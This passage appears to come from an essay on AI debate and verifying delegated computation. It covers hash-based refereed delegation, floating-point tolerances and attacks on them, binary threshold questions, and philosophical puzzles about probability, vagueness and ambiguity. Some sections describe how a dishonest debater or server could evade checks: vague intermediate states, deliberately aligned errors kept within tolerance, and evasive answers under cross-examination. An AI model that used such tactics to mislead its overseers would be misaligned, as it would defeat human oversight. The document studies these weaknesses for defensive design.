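Hashes also prevent a kind of evasion that worried Barnes and colleagues. Suppose a dishonest debater says a computation went from state X through state Y to state Z. If Z does not follow from X, either the step from X to Y is wrong or the step from Y to Z is. But if the states are too large for the judge to read, the debater can describe Y vaguely. One version of Y may follow from X and another may lead to Z, even though no version does both, so the honest debater can't tell which step to attack. A server that has sent a hash of Y is committed to one version.

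*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a longer paper by the same three researchers, describes a prototype for Windows programs, which they tried on commercial cloud servers. Arbitrum and Optimism, two systems that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, later adopted the idea to settle disputes.

Arun and colleagues adapted refereed delegation to neural networks. Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters takes around 15 seconds, which is too slow to do after every training step, so the servers save checkpoints only occasionally. When the referee finds two neighbouring checkpoints between which the runs diverge, both servers repeat the training between them and save checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the servers repeat less than 6% of the training in a dispute. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1%, but the storage needed rises from a few hundred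 gigabytes to a few terabytes.

Once the referee has found the training step where the runs diverge, it runs a second search to find the first operator whose results differ. An operator is a single operation in the network, such as one matrix multiplication. The hash for each training step combines the hashes of its operators, so a server can't change its account between the two searches. If the servers disagree about an operator's inputs, the referee can settle it from the hashes. If they disagree about its output, the referee has to run the operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the whole model.

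This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof that the server ran the program correctly, which Arun and colleagues estimate takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. But the client needs at least one honest server. If all the servers are dishonest, the referee catches all but one and accepts the last one's wrong output.

### When honest machines get different results

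Bisection works only if two honest servers always produce exactly the same numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, often don't. They use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a 16-bit format with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. If a computer adds the first two and then the third, it gets 1. If it adds the last two first, their exact sum is −65503, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds it to −65504, adds 65504, and gets 0. A similar calculation with four terms gave 0 on one model of Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another.

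A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel units, and different GPU models combine the pieces in different orders. Two honest servers may therefore disagree in the last digits soon after they start. Comparing hashes makes this worse, because a change in one digit produces a completely different hash, so a small difference looks the same as a large one. The search for the first difference may stop at a harmless rounding difference and miss a server that cheats a thousand steps later. The referee may also wrongly accuse an honest server, because the referee's own machine may round differently from both servers.

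One solution is to make the numbers exact again. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs floating-point operations in the same order on every machine. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. A GPU running RepOps can calculate the entries in any order but must add the terms within each entry one after another. This reduces how much work the GPU can do in parallel, so programs take longer. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the standard software on DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters, and on two of Meta's Llama models.

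| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The client also has to pay at least two servers to do the same work. In early 2025, RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often at lower precision.

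Other systems replace floating point with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. As the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, this changes the numbers the model works with, so the client is no longer checking quite the same model.

Badash and colleagues instead left the GPUs unchanged. They used a series of tests to work out how Nvidia's chips order and round their sums, then wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. It matched every digit in all their tests, including multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The server can therefore run at full speed, and an auditor who knows which GPU it used can check the result exactly. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia chips. The program reproduces only matrix multiplication, but other software already reproduces many simpler operations.

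### Giving the referee a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) allows for the rounding differences by giving the search a tolerance. One party runs a model and publishes the result. A challenger who reruns it and gets a result outside the tolerance can open a dispute. In each round, the first party divides the disputed part of the network into slices, and the challenger picks the first slice whose output is outside the tolerance, thereby accepting the results of all the earlier slices. At the end, the two sides agree on the inputs to one operator and disagree only about its output.

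Everyone has to agree on the tolerances beforehand, since two honest parties might otherwise disagree about which slice is at fault. Yao and colleagues set them in two ways. They first calculated how large a rounding error each operator could produce, using the same reasoning as for *L*. If an operator calculates *f* from inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and each input *x*ᵢ has an error of ε*ᵢ*, the error in the result is at most about

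Σ |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ| ε*ᵢ* + *u*|*f*|.

Here ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how quickly the result changes when that input changes, and *u* is the largest relative error a single rounding can cause. The first term covers errors carried over from the operator's inputs, and the second covers the new rounding error.

If a sum takes *k* additions, its worst-case rounding error is about *ku* times the total size of the numbers in the sum. But rounding errors usually cancel partly, because some are upward and others downward. If they are independent and average zero, a limit of about 4*u*√*k* holds at least 99.93% of the time, and Yao and colleagues preferred this tighter limit.

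The gap between *k* and √*k* also shows how much a dishonest party gains from a tolerance. Honest errors point in random directions, but a dishonest party can make all its errors point the same way, and a referee who looks at a single addition can't tell which kind of error it contains. Over 10,000 additions, honest errors of typical size *t* add up to around 100*t*, while deliberate errors of the same size add up to 10,000*t*.

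They based their second set of tolerances on measurement. They ran each model on 50 inputs, compared the results from four kinds of GPU, and allowed three times the largest differences. For the two language models they tested, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones.

Neither method rules out small errors accumulating across the network. Yao and colleagues considered it impractical to carry the calculated limits from one operator to the next through a deep network, so they attacked their own system instead. They used an optimisation program that altered the operators' results, within the tolerances, to try to make the network give a particular wrong answer.

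The attack never succeeded with the measured tolerances, even when Yao and colleagues made them up to three times looser. With the worst-case limits, it succeeded in 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large, which they used to classify text, when the target was one of the easiest wrong answers. The tighter calculated limit reduced this to zero for BERT-large, but still let through up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B, a larger language model. So the amount of error the referee would tolerate determined whether small errors could add up to a wrong answer.

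Yao and colleagues also found that ordinary rounding differences did not grow steadily through a network. This suggests that these networks magnify small random errors much less than a worst-case calculation would predict. But the failure of one kind of attack doesn't prove that every attack would fail. Badash and colleagues object more generally to treating small numerical differences as harmless, because such methods lack formal guarantees and a dishonest provider might exploit them.

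The tighter tolerances also require more trust. If the disputed output is outside the calculated limit, the party that published it loses at once. If it is inside that limit but outside the measured tolerance, a committee reruns the operator and votes. The committee needs an honest majority, whereas the original form of refereed delegation needs only one honest server.

In return, the system has much less overhead than RepOps when nobody cheats, adding 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds when the parties halved the network each time, and required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. But new hardware or software can push honest results outside the measured tolerances, so someone has to keep measuring them.

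A tolerance doesn't help when the network has to make a choice. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and if the two highest scores are almost equal, a harmless rounding difference can change which word it picks and everything it writes afterwards. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for breaking near-ties, so that honest machines pick the same word. But the machines would then have to agree on which scores count as nearly tied, and rounding could still make them disagree when the gap between scores is close to the cutoff.

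## Replacing a graded question with yes-or-no questions

When two debaters give different wrong numbers, the judge can ask a yes-or-no question instead. For example, Alice says that a loaded die comes up six on 0.6 of its throws, and Bob says 0.8. If the judge asks whether the share is at least 0.75, Alice has to say no and Bob has to say yes, so exactly one of them is right. Alice is right, because the true share is 0.7.

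The judge learns from that answer only that the share is below 0.75, but can keep asking. If each question uses the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves the range. The table shows the correct answers for a share of 0.7.

| Is the share at least... | Correct answer | Range that remains | Throws needed to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5? | Yes | 0.5 to 1 | 21 |
| 0.75? | No | 0.5 to 0.75 | 340 |
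| 0.625? | Yes | 0.625 to 0.75 | 150 |
| 0.6875? | Yes | 0.6875 to 0.75 | 5,400 |
| 0.71875? | No | 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 2,400 |
| 0.703125? | No | 0.6875 to 0.703125 | 86,000 |
| 0.6953125? | Yes | 0.6953125 to 0.703125 | 38,000 |

Seven questions narrow the share to a range 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. In general, *n* questions narrow it to a range 1/2ⁿ wide, so ten are enough to find the share to within a thousandth.

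### Hard questions that hardly matter

The last column of the table gives roughly how many throws are needed for the gap between the true share and the threshold to be twice the typical random error. Twenty-one throws are enough to tell 0.7 from 0.5, but telling 0.7 from 0.703125 takes about 86,000.

The hardest questions are also the least important. A judge who gets the first question wrong will estimate at least 0.2 too low, while one who gets only the sixth wrong will be off by about 0.01 at most. But debaters get the same reward for winning either debate, so they may put most of their effort into questions that barely affect the estimate. The verdicts on those questions will also be close to random, which makes them poor training data.

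It therefore helps to choose a threshold that a decision depends on. If a casino will throw out any die that comes up six more than 20% of the time, the debaters can argue about whether the probability of a six is above 0.2 and ignore other thresholds.

A threshold doesn't remove the judge's tolerance, though. The contractor who billed £40 million for a million invoices that should have come to £39 million now has to defend the false claim that the correct total is at least £40 million. To do so, the contractor gives a minimum for each half of the pile, and the two minimums add up to £40 million. At least one must be too high, so the opponent always has a false claim to recurse on. But the last claim may be that the correct amount on one invoice is at least £40, when it is £39. An auditor who lets a £1 error pass will accept that too.

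### Answers that contradict each other

Repeated halving can't produce contradictory answers, because each new threshold lies inside the range left by the earlier answers. But the judge can't recover from an early mistake. If the judge wrongly decides that the share of sixes is below 0.5, the correct answer to each of the next six questions is yes, and the judge ends up with a range just below 0.5. Someone who checks for this pattern can take the six yeses as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

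Separate debates about each threshold avoid this problem but may contradict each other. One judge may decide that the share is at least 0.75 while another decides that it is below 0.625. No number fits both verdicts, even if each looks reasonable by itself, so someone has to decide which to overturn.

Contradictions between probabilities can be harder to spot. Suppose the verdict in one debate is that a bridge has at least a 0.6 probability of holding, and in another that it has at least a 0.6 probability of failing. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so at least one verdict is wrong.

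### What makes "at least 0.7" true or false

The judge can measure how often the die lands on six. By contrast, the yes-or-no question "Is the probability that this bridge will hold at least 0.7?" may have no correct answer, because testing the bridge would show only whether it holds. One engineer's credence may be 0.6 and another's 0.8 without either having made a mistake.

The question has a correct answer only if its author specifies what determines the probability. This could be a frequency, such as the share of bridges of the same design that have held under the same load. It could be a procedure, such as running a particular simulation 1,000 times with published inputs and counting the runs in which the bridge holds. Or the author could state some evidence and ask how probable the claim is given that evidence.

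The philosopher Kyburg (1983) develops the last of these ideas in *Rational Belief*. Kyburg defines the probability of a statement relative to everything a person has accepted, and bases it on a frequency that the person knows. In one example, John will go to the movies only if he draws a black chip from an urn. Someone who knows only that 60% to 70% of the chips are black should put the probability that he goes between 0.6 and 0.7. If they then learn that John always picks a round chip, and that only 15% to 20% of the round chips are black, the probability falls to between 0.15 and 0.2. So "the probability is at least 0.6" is true on the first body of evidence and false on the second, and two debaters who rely on different evidence can both be right.

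Because Kyburg's probabilities are ranges, a threshold can fall inside one. Before anyone mentions the round chips, for example, the evidence doesn't establish whether the probability is at least 0.65. Asking instead whether the bottom of the range is at least 0.65 would get a definite no.

Debaters who agree on the evidence may still disagree about which frequency to use, which philosophers call the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes the case of Charles Shonubi, who was arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin after making seven earlier trips. Using data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the airport, a prosecution expert calculated a 99% probability that he had smuggled at least 2,090.2 grams on those earlier trips. Another expert objected that smugglers probably carry more as they gain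 experience, and that the data might not represent his early trips. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, but nobody would have used data on toll collectors to estimate the amount. To debate whether the probability was at least 0.99, the debaters would have needed to settle which group to use, unless the question named one.

### Answering yes to whatever is probable enough

A cruder repair is to round, so that the judge answers yes to the claim itself whenever its probability reaches some threshold, say 0.9. The judge then decides that the bridge will hold, rather than that it has at least a 90% chance of holding. In philosophy, the Lockean thesis is the view that belief is just a high enough credence. Silva describes several puzzles that challenge it in *The Lockean Thesis*, including the lottery and preface paradoxes.

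Suppose an argument has ten steps and its conclusion is true only if every step is. Each step has a probability of 0.95, which meets the judge's threshold, so the judge accepts them all. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.599. The judge has therefore drawn a conclusion whose probability is far below the threshold.

If the steps aren't independent, the probability could be higher or lower. At best, they all fail in the same 5% of cases, which leaves 0.95. At worst, no two ever fail together. Each step then fails in a different 5% of cases, so something goes wrong in 50% of cases and the probability is only 0.5. It can't be lower than that, because the chance that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*,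 proves this rule for two claims as

1 − P(*x* and *y*) ≤ (1 − P(*x*)) + (1 − P(*y*)),

and applying it repeatedly covers any number of claims.

After rounding, an opponent can't always trace a wrong answer to a wrong leaf. That guarantee requires a composition rule that gives the correct answer whenever the sub-answers are correct. Logical AND is such a rule when "yes" means "true", but not when it means "has a probability of at least 0.9". The correct answer is then yes for all ten steps and no for the conclusion, so the opponent has no wrong sub-answer to attack. The opponent can object to the inference instead, but the judge then needs the probabilities that rounding removed. A delivery route with 100 depots has the same problem when each depot looks reliable but the whole route is not.

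Makinson compares joining claims to compressing an image because each join may lose some probability. People should therefore join claims sparingly and start from claims well above the threshold. If each of ten steps has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten are true is guaranteed to be at least 0.9. For a tree with a million leaves, the same guarantee allows each leaf only about a one in ten million chance of being false, and few judges could be that sure of anything they had to check by eye.

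### The lottery paradox

Kyburg first presented a more extreme example at a meeting in 1959. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and a person accepts anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the person accepts that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If they may combine the claims they accept into one, they must accept that every ticket will lose, even though they also accept that one will win.

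Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a lottery with enough tickets recreates the problem. Kyburg's version had a million tickets, each with a 0.999999 probability of losing.

One reply is that nobody should believe a ticket will lose until the draw. Kyburg thought this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world, since few of their beliefs are more certain than that one. He called it "grotesquely arbitrary" to accept the claim for some tickets and reject it for others, because the evidence is the same for all of them. He also thought that refusing to accept the claim for any ticket would undermine ordinary statistical tests. Researchers reject a hypothesis when their sample would be too improbable if it were true, which amounts to assuming that they have not drawn the winning ticket.

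Kyburg instead gave up closure under conjunction, the principle that anyone who reasonably accepts two claims may also accept the single claim that both are true. On his view, a person may still draw conclusions from any single accepted claim, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself.

The threshold can depend on what is at stake. Kyburg suggested 0.95 for ordinary life, where people rarely consider bets at odds longer than 20 to 1, and 0.99 or 0.999 for decisions such as buying insurance. But the contradiction can arise at any of these thresholds.

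### The preface paradox

A lottery is unusual because everyone knows the exact odds. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar problem without any numbers. Someone writes a long book and believes each statement in it. Readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer says in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. All these beliefs seem reasonable, but they can't all be true. Makinson's example was the preface to a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

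Makinson tentatively proposed that each of the author's beliefs was rational but that the collection was not, so the author would have to change something. In 2012, Makinson considered what that would involve. The author could delete the warning, which would ignore their experience. They could remove statements until they were sure no mistakes remained, but the book would be very thin. Or they could keep checking, which is the best choice until it takes too much effort. Makinson concluded that people may tolerate an inconsistency if it involves many beliefs and would take a lot of effort to remove.

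Tolerating inconsistency could be dangerous in a debate, where judges often catch a dishonest player by finding a contradiction. A player who has contradicted themselves could reply that authors do so in every preface. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about philosophy. A paradox is usually a small set of plausible claims that can't all be true, so if inconsistency is acceptable, it is unclear why anyone tries to solve paradoxes. The encyclopedia suggests Kyburg might answer that inconsistency is tolerable only when it is spread over many beliefs.

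Under Makinson's inequality, if *k* claims can't all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so the claims can't all have probabilities above (*k* − 1)/*k*. The limit for three such claims is 2/3, so a debater who is 90% confident in each has made a mistake, and the judge can penalise it. With a hundred such claims the limit rises to 99%, so a debater may be 99% confident in each without making a mistake.

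### The conjunction problem in court

In many civil cases, the plaintiff must show that their claims are more likely true than not, which lawyers who use probability interpret as a probability above 0.5. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1977 that a plaintiff could prove each of two necessary claims and still fall below 0.5 on the case as a whole. If each claim has a probability of 0.7 and they are independent, both are true with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Common law courts arguably treat two proven claims as jointly proven, and Cohen took this as evidence that courts don't reason with probabilities.

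The probability that two claims are both true depends on whether the claims are independent. If each has a probability of 0.7, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Claims that rest on the same witness may be true or false together, but courts can't count on this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies, including Cheng's proposal to compare the plaintiff's account with each specific alternative. In the example above, the probability that both claims are true is 0.49. The probability is 0.21 that only the first is true, 0.21 that only the second is true, and 0.09 that neither is. The plaintiff wins because the plaintiff's account is more probable than each alternative. Urbaniak objected that the defendant needs only one of the three alternatives to be true, and their probabilities add up to 0.51. So the result depends on whether the court treats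 the defence as one account or three.

Dawid suggested measuring the strength of the evidence instead of the probability of the claim, using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. He argued that several independent pieces of testimony together give more support than any one of them. But Urbaniak showed that when the evidence for two claims is used to support their conjunction, the combined ratio can still be lower than the ratio for either claim alone.

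Other scholars would require the plaintiff to prove the whole case as well as each part. This agrees with Kyburg, since proving the parts no longer counts as proving the whole. In a holistic version, there are no separate verdicts, and the only question is how probable the entire account is given all the evidence. A jury can try to answer that because it hears the whole case, but a debate judge who sees only one leaf can't.

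Another option is to keep only credences. The judge passes each subclaim's probability up to the next level and rounds to yes or no only once, at the end, if a decision requires it. This avoids the lottery paradox, because the judge can give each ticket a 0.99 probability of losing, and give a probability of 0 to all of them losing, without accepting any of these claims outright. But the credences for the subclaims are not enough to calculate the credence for the conclusion, because the judge also needs to know how the subclaims depend on one another. This option also brings back graded answers between levels, so small errors in them can build up.

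Debate designers therefore can't simply adopt one of these solutions. Giving up closure under conjunction keeps the answers binary but removes the rule that connects the leaves to the root, while relying only on credences preserves that connection but makes the answers graded.

### Panels that vote on each subclaim

A panel of judges can run into the same trouble even if none of its members has any doubts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, assume that each member says yes or no, and explicitly set credences aside. They use an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

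| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Voting by majority, the panel accepts that there was a contract and a breach but rejects the conclusion that follows, even though each judge is consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma because the panel must either overrule a majority of its members or contradict itself.

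In another of their examples, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the purchase. If these workers were the panel in a debate and voted only on the claim the debate ended on, the player defending the purchase would win whichever claim the opponent attacked, even though nobody on the panel supported the purchase.

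List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can fix this if it must work for any combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike and treat all claims alike. Any such rule will sometimes produce verdicts that leave a question unanswered, contradict each other or omit something that follows from them. In the case of the three judges, "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there were not both" each receive two votes, so a rule that treats members and claims alike must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the panel rejects all three, it must accept that there were both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract, which it has rejected.

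One solution is to vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, which would make the defendant liable. But the result depends on which questions count as premises. Suppose the panel instead votes on whether there was a contract, and on whether the questions about contract and breach have the same answer. A majority says yes to the first question, but judges 1 and 2 say no to the second. It follows that there was no breach, so the defendant is not liable. In a debate, the players choose how to split the question, so a player could choose the split that gives the answer they want.

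Another option is to have a single judge give every verdict, as in the mathematical model of debate. This judge can still be wrong, but a consistent judge won't accept both premises and reject the conclusion. A debate loses this protection if different people judge different leaves.

The panel could also require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that *k* accepted claims will never contradict each other if each needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. The same limit applies to probabilities, for much the same reason. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject each accepted claim, so at least one member accepts them all. That member's views are consistent, so the accepted claims are too. But with three claims and three judges, the rule requires unanimity, and the panel may be unable to answer many questions.

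List proved that an odd-sized panel's majority verdicts will be consistent if its members can stand in a row so that, for every claim, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. Threshold questions about a single quantity meet this condition. If three judges put a die's share of sixes at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, they can stand in that order, and the majority will agree with the second judge at every threshold. But if the panel must judge two quantities, such as the die's share of sixes and its weight, the middle judge on one may not be the middle judge on the other, and the majority can contradict itself again on a question that depends on both.

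## Claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false

A panel can vote on whether a contract was valid because that question has a right answer, even if the members disagree about it. Other yes-or-no questions have no right answer, or have one only once someone supplies a missing detail. Demski reported that Misha Yagudin objected to binary questions because too many complex questions turn out to have answers like "it depends" or "both are wrong". The most useful reply may then be to point out a wrong or fuzzy assumption in the question, which a debater limited to yes or no can't do. Debaters forced to choose will end up arguing about what the question means, which probably won't help the person who asked.

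What a debate can do about this depends on why neither answer fits.

### Questions that assume something false

Barnes and Christiano mention the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so "yes" is wrong, but "no" seems to imply that there is a king with hair. Philosophers call this presupposition failure, because the sentence depends on a false assumption.

Suppose one debater has to argue that the king of France is bald and the other that he has hair. Neither gains by mentioning that France is a republic, since that would undermine both cases. A judge who accepts whatever both debaters accept will then conclude that France has a king.

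Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the King of France is bald" combines three claims: France has a king, it has only one, and he is bald. A debater who answers "no" then has to refute only one of these, and the judge can look up whether France has a king. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that a speaker who uses the sentence presupposes that there is a king rather than claiming it, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Debate designers can avoid taking sides by stipulating that "no" means only "it is not the case that the King of France is bald". But someone who hears only that the answer was "no" can easily take it to mean that France has a king who isn't bald.

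### Answers that depend on something unstated

The answer to "Will the bridge hold?" may be yes for a car and no for a freight train. If Alice says yes, thinking of the car, and Bob says no, thinking of the train, both are right. The usual fix is to specify the load in the question. A debater could also defend a conditional answer, that the bridge will hold loads of up to 40 tonnes and no more. That claim is either true or false, so an opponent can deny it.

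The problems in the OpenAI physics debates often left such details open. Barnes and Christiano let the debaters consult a "question-definer", who saw none of the debate and made final rulings on what the problem meant. This person could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications were normal, but didn't see the answer to the problem under debate.

That suits a textbook problem, whose author had a particular situation in mind. But someone who asks "Should we build this bridge?" may not have decided how much delay they would accept to save money. One commenter on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues was unsure whether a question's meaning should include things the questioner doesn't know when asking it. If it should, the debaters may have to argue about what the questioner would say after more thought, which could be as hard as the original question.

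### Asking which answer is better

Barnes and Christiano also changed the judge's task to deciding which of two answers to a question is better, because it is often unclear whether a claim counts as true. Each debater writes sub-questions and answers them, and the opponent may propose different answers. A judge doesn't need a theory of presupposition to see that "France has no king" is a better answer than "he is bald".

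The same change helps with degrees of truth. If "he is bald" is 0.6 true of a man, the judge may not know whether to say yes or no, but can still decide whether "he is bald" describes him better than "he has a full head of hair". Unless the two descriptions are equally good, exactly one debater deserves to win.

The judge only ranks the two answers, so the winner may still be poor. The judge also needs a standard for "better". Barnes and colleagues told judges to prefer the more accurate and helpful answer, but accuracy and helpfulness can conflict. For someone trying to find the man in a crowd, "he is bald" is more helpful than an exact count of his hairs, though the count is more accurate.

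It is also unclear when comparisons of the parts support a comparison of the wholes. Fermüller, Lang and Pavlova describe a game for Gödel logic where they do. Players break down a claim about which of two complex statements is truer into comparisons between simple statements. In Gödel logic, an "and" statement is as true as its less true part. Suppose Alice claims that "he is bald and tall" is at least as true as "he is old". For this to hold, "he is bald" and "he is tall" must each be at least as true as "he is old", so Bob can choose either one for Alice to defend. The judge then compares two simple statements without having to assign a number to either.

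This works because the order of the parts is enough to find the smaller one. It isn't enough to find their sum. Suppose a building needs £10 million each of labour and materials. Alice estimates £11 million for each, and Bob estimates £12 million for labour and £8 million for materials. Alice is closer on both sub-questions, but her total is £2 million too high and Bob's is right.

### Claims with more than one meaning

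Some claims are true in one sense and false in another, like the dishonest player's claim about the primes "between 5 and 10". Judges can't simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

In the OpenAI debates about an iceberg with an air bubble, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. "Displacement" could mean the space the ice takes up under water or the larger amount of water its weight pushes aside. "Weight" could include or leave out the slight lift from the surrounding air. Any of these differences could decide whether a statement was correct.

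A debater can cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent to make it choose between the meanings of an ambiguous phrase. For example, when the dishonest debater argues that the sinking iceberg will make water spill out of the tub, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.

If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the inference that water will spill. If the copy includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both meanings, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the evasive replies to the judge.

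The debater can ask the copy a question about ten times and choose which reply to show, so if the copy keeps changing its answer, the debater can use that as evidence against it. The judge reads only what the debaters quote. In the mathematical model, Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in exponential time. That evidence may be exponentially long, so the judge could never read it, but a debater who answers every question about it consistently has in effect committed to all of it.

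Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes for copying. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer may replay the debate from where the phrase first appeared. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could go back repeatedly. In another, which they hadn't tested, each debater has a teammate who leaves the room and later answers the same question, having seen only the earlier part of the debate.

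Barnes and colleagues had doubts about cross-examination even for AI systems. A debater may find a way to answer so evasively that no answer is specific enough to use. Cross-examination also rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is the same system too. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose if they make different moves but can't coordinate secretly. They thought this game had no equilibrium, so training might be unstable.

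### Words without a sharp boundary

Cross-examination is much less useful when a word is vague. If asked what "bald" means, the copy might reply "fewer than 10,000 hairs". The judge can then count the hairs, but the debaters have replaced the original question with one about a number. That is fine if a clinic needs a cutoff for a trial. But if the question was whether the man is bald, the debaters disagree about the cutoff itself.

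A reader of the writeup gave the example "Are viruses alive?" and said that people dealt with this question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or a no. A debate could allow that outcome, or call a tie, but might then produce many uninformative ties. Questions of value are even harder, because someone who asks whether it is right to take action A or action B may agree that "right" is too vague but still has to choose.

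Barnes and colleagues suggest a rule for evasive debaters that is also useful here. A debater who replies that it isn't really correct to call a claim true or false shouldn't be able to use that claim to advance an argument. If both debaters say this about "viruses are alive", neither can build on it, and they have to argue from clearer facts, such as that viruses can copy themselves only inside cells.

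A stricter rule could punish honest debaters. Another reader proposed that a challenger ask a yes-or-no question and win outright if the opponent and the opponent's teammate give different answers. The same reader noted that the challenger could ask something obscure and irrelevant, such as an elaborate version of "if a tree falls in the forest", which two honest people might well answer differently. The same could happen with any borderline case.

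### The sorites paradox

Philosophers have long used the sorites paradox to study vague words. Imagine a row of men numbered from 0 to 1,000. Man 0 has no hair, and each man has 100 more hairs than the one before, so man 1,000 has 100,000. Man 0 is bald. Adding 100 hairs doesn't seem enough to stop a man from being bald, so if man 0 is bald, man 1 is too, and if man 1 is bald, so is man 2. After a thousand such steps, it follows that man 1,000 is bald, which is plainly false.

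If every claim is either true or false, at least one step must be false, so somewhere a bald man stands next to a man who isn't bald. Some philosophers think this boundary exists but nobody can find it. In a debate, however, the honest player has to choose a step to attack. Whichever one they choose, the judge will see two men who look the same and will probably accept the step.

Degrees of truth give a different diagnosis. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz developed a logic in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. If *v*(A) is the degree of truth of A, then the degree of truth of "if A, then B" is

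min(1, 1 − *v*(A) + *v*(B)).

The conditional "if A, then B" is completely true unless B is less true than A, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference. Suppose the truth of "man *n* is bald" falls evenly from 1 for man 0 to 0 for man 1,000. Each step from one man to the next then has a degree of truth of 0.999, so the judge is right to find every step almost true, but the conclusion that man 1,000 is bald has a degree of 0.

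Łukasiewicz logic has two kinds of "and". With the weak "and", a combined statement is as true as its least true part, so all thousand steps together are still 0.999 true. The strong "and" adds up the shortfalls, and gives A and B together a degree of

max(0, *v*(A) + *v*(B) − 1).

A thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1, so the claim that joins all the steps with the strong "and" is completely false. The chances of error in a set of uncertain claims add up in a similar way, but their sum is only the highest possible chance that at least one is wrong. Here the sum is how far the joined claim actually falls short of full truth, and nobody is uncertain about how much hair any of the men has.

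The shortfalls add up to 1 even if the truth falls unevenly. If it drops faster in the middle of the row, the steps there have larger shortfalls and the others have smaller ones.

### Arguing down to a graded leaf

Players can argue about some graded statements with almost no change to the rules. Fermüller's *Hintikka-Style Semantic Games for Fuzzy Logics* starts from a game that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka devised for true-or-false statements. Alice begins by defending a statement and Bob by attacking it. The attacker chooses which part of "A and B" they continue with, and the defender chooses for "A or B". For "not A", they continue with A and swap roles. When they reach a simple claim, its defender wins if it is true. Alice can force a win exactly when the original statement is true.

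To allow for degrees of truth, Fermüller changes only the payoffs. If the last claim is 0.6 true, its defender receives 0.6 and the attacker receives 0.4. Suppose Alice defends "he is bald and tall, or he is old", where "bald" is 0.6 true, "tall" 0.9 and "old" 0.5. Alice could choose "old" and receive 0.5. If she chooses "bald and tall" instead, Bob will choose "bald", the less true part, and she will receive 0.6. With best play on both sides, her payoff is

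max(min(0.6, 0.9), 0.5) = 0.6.

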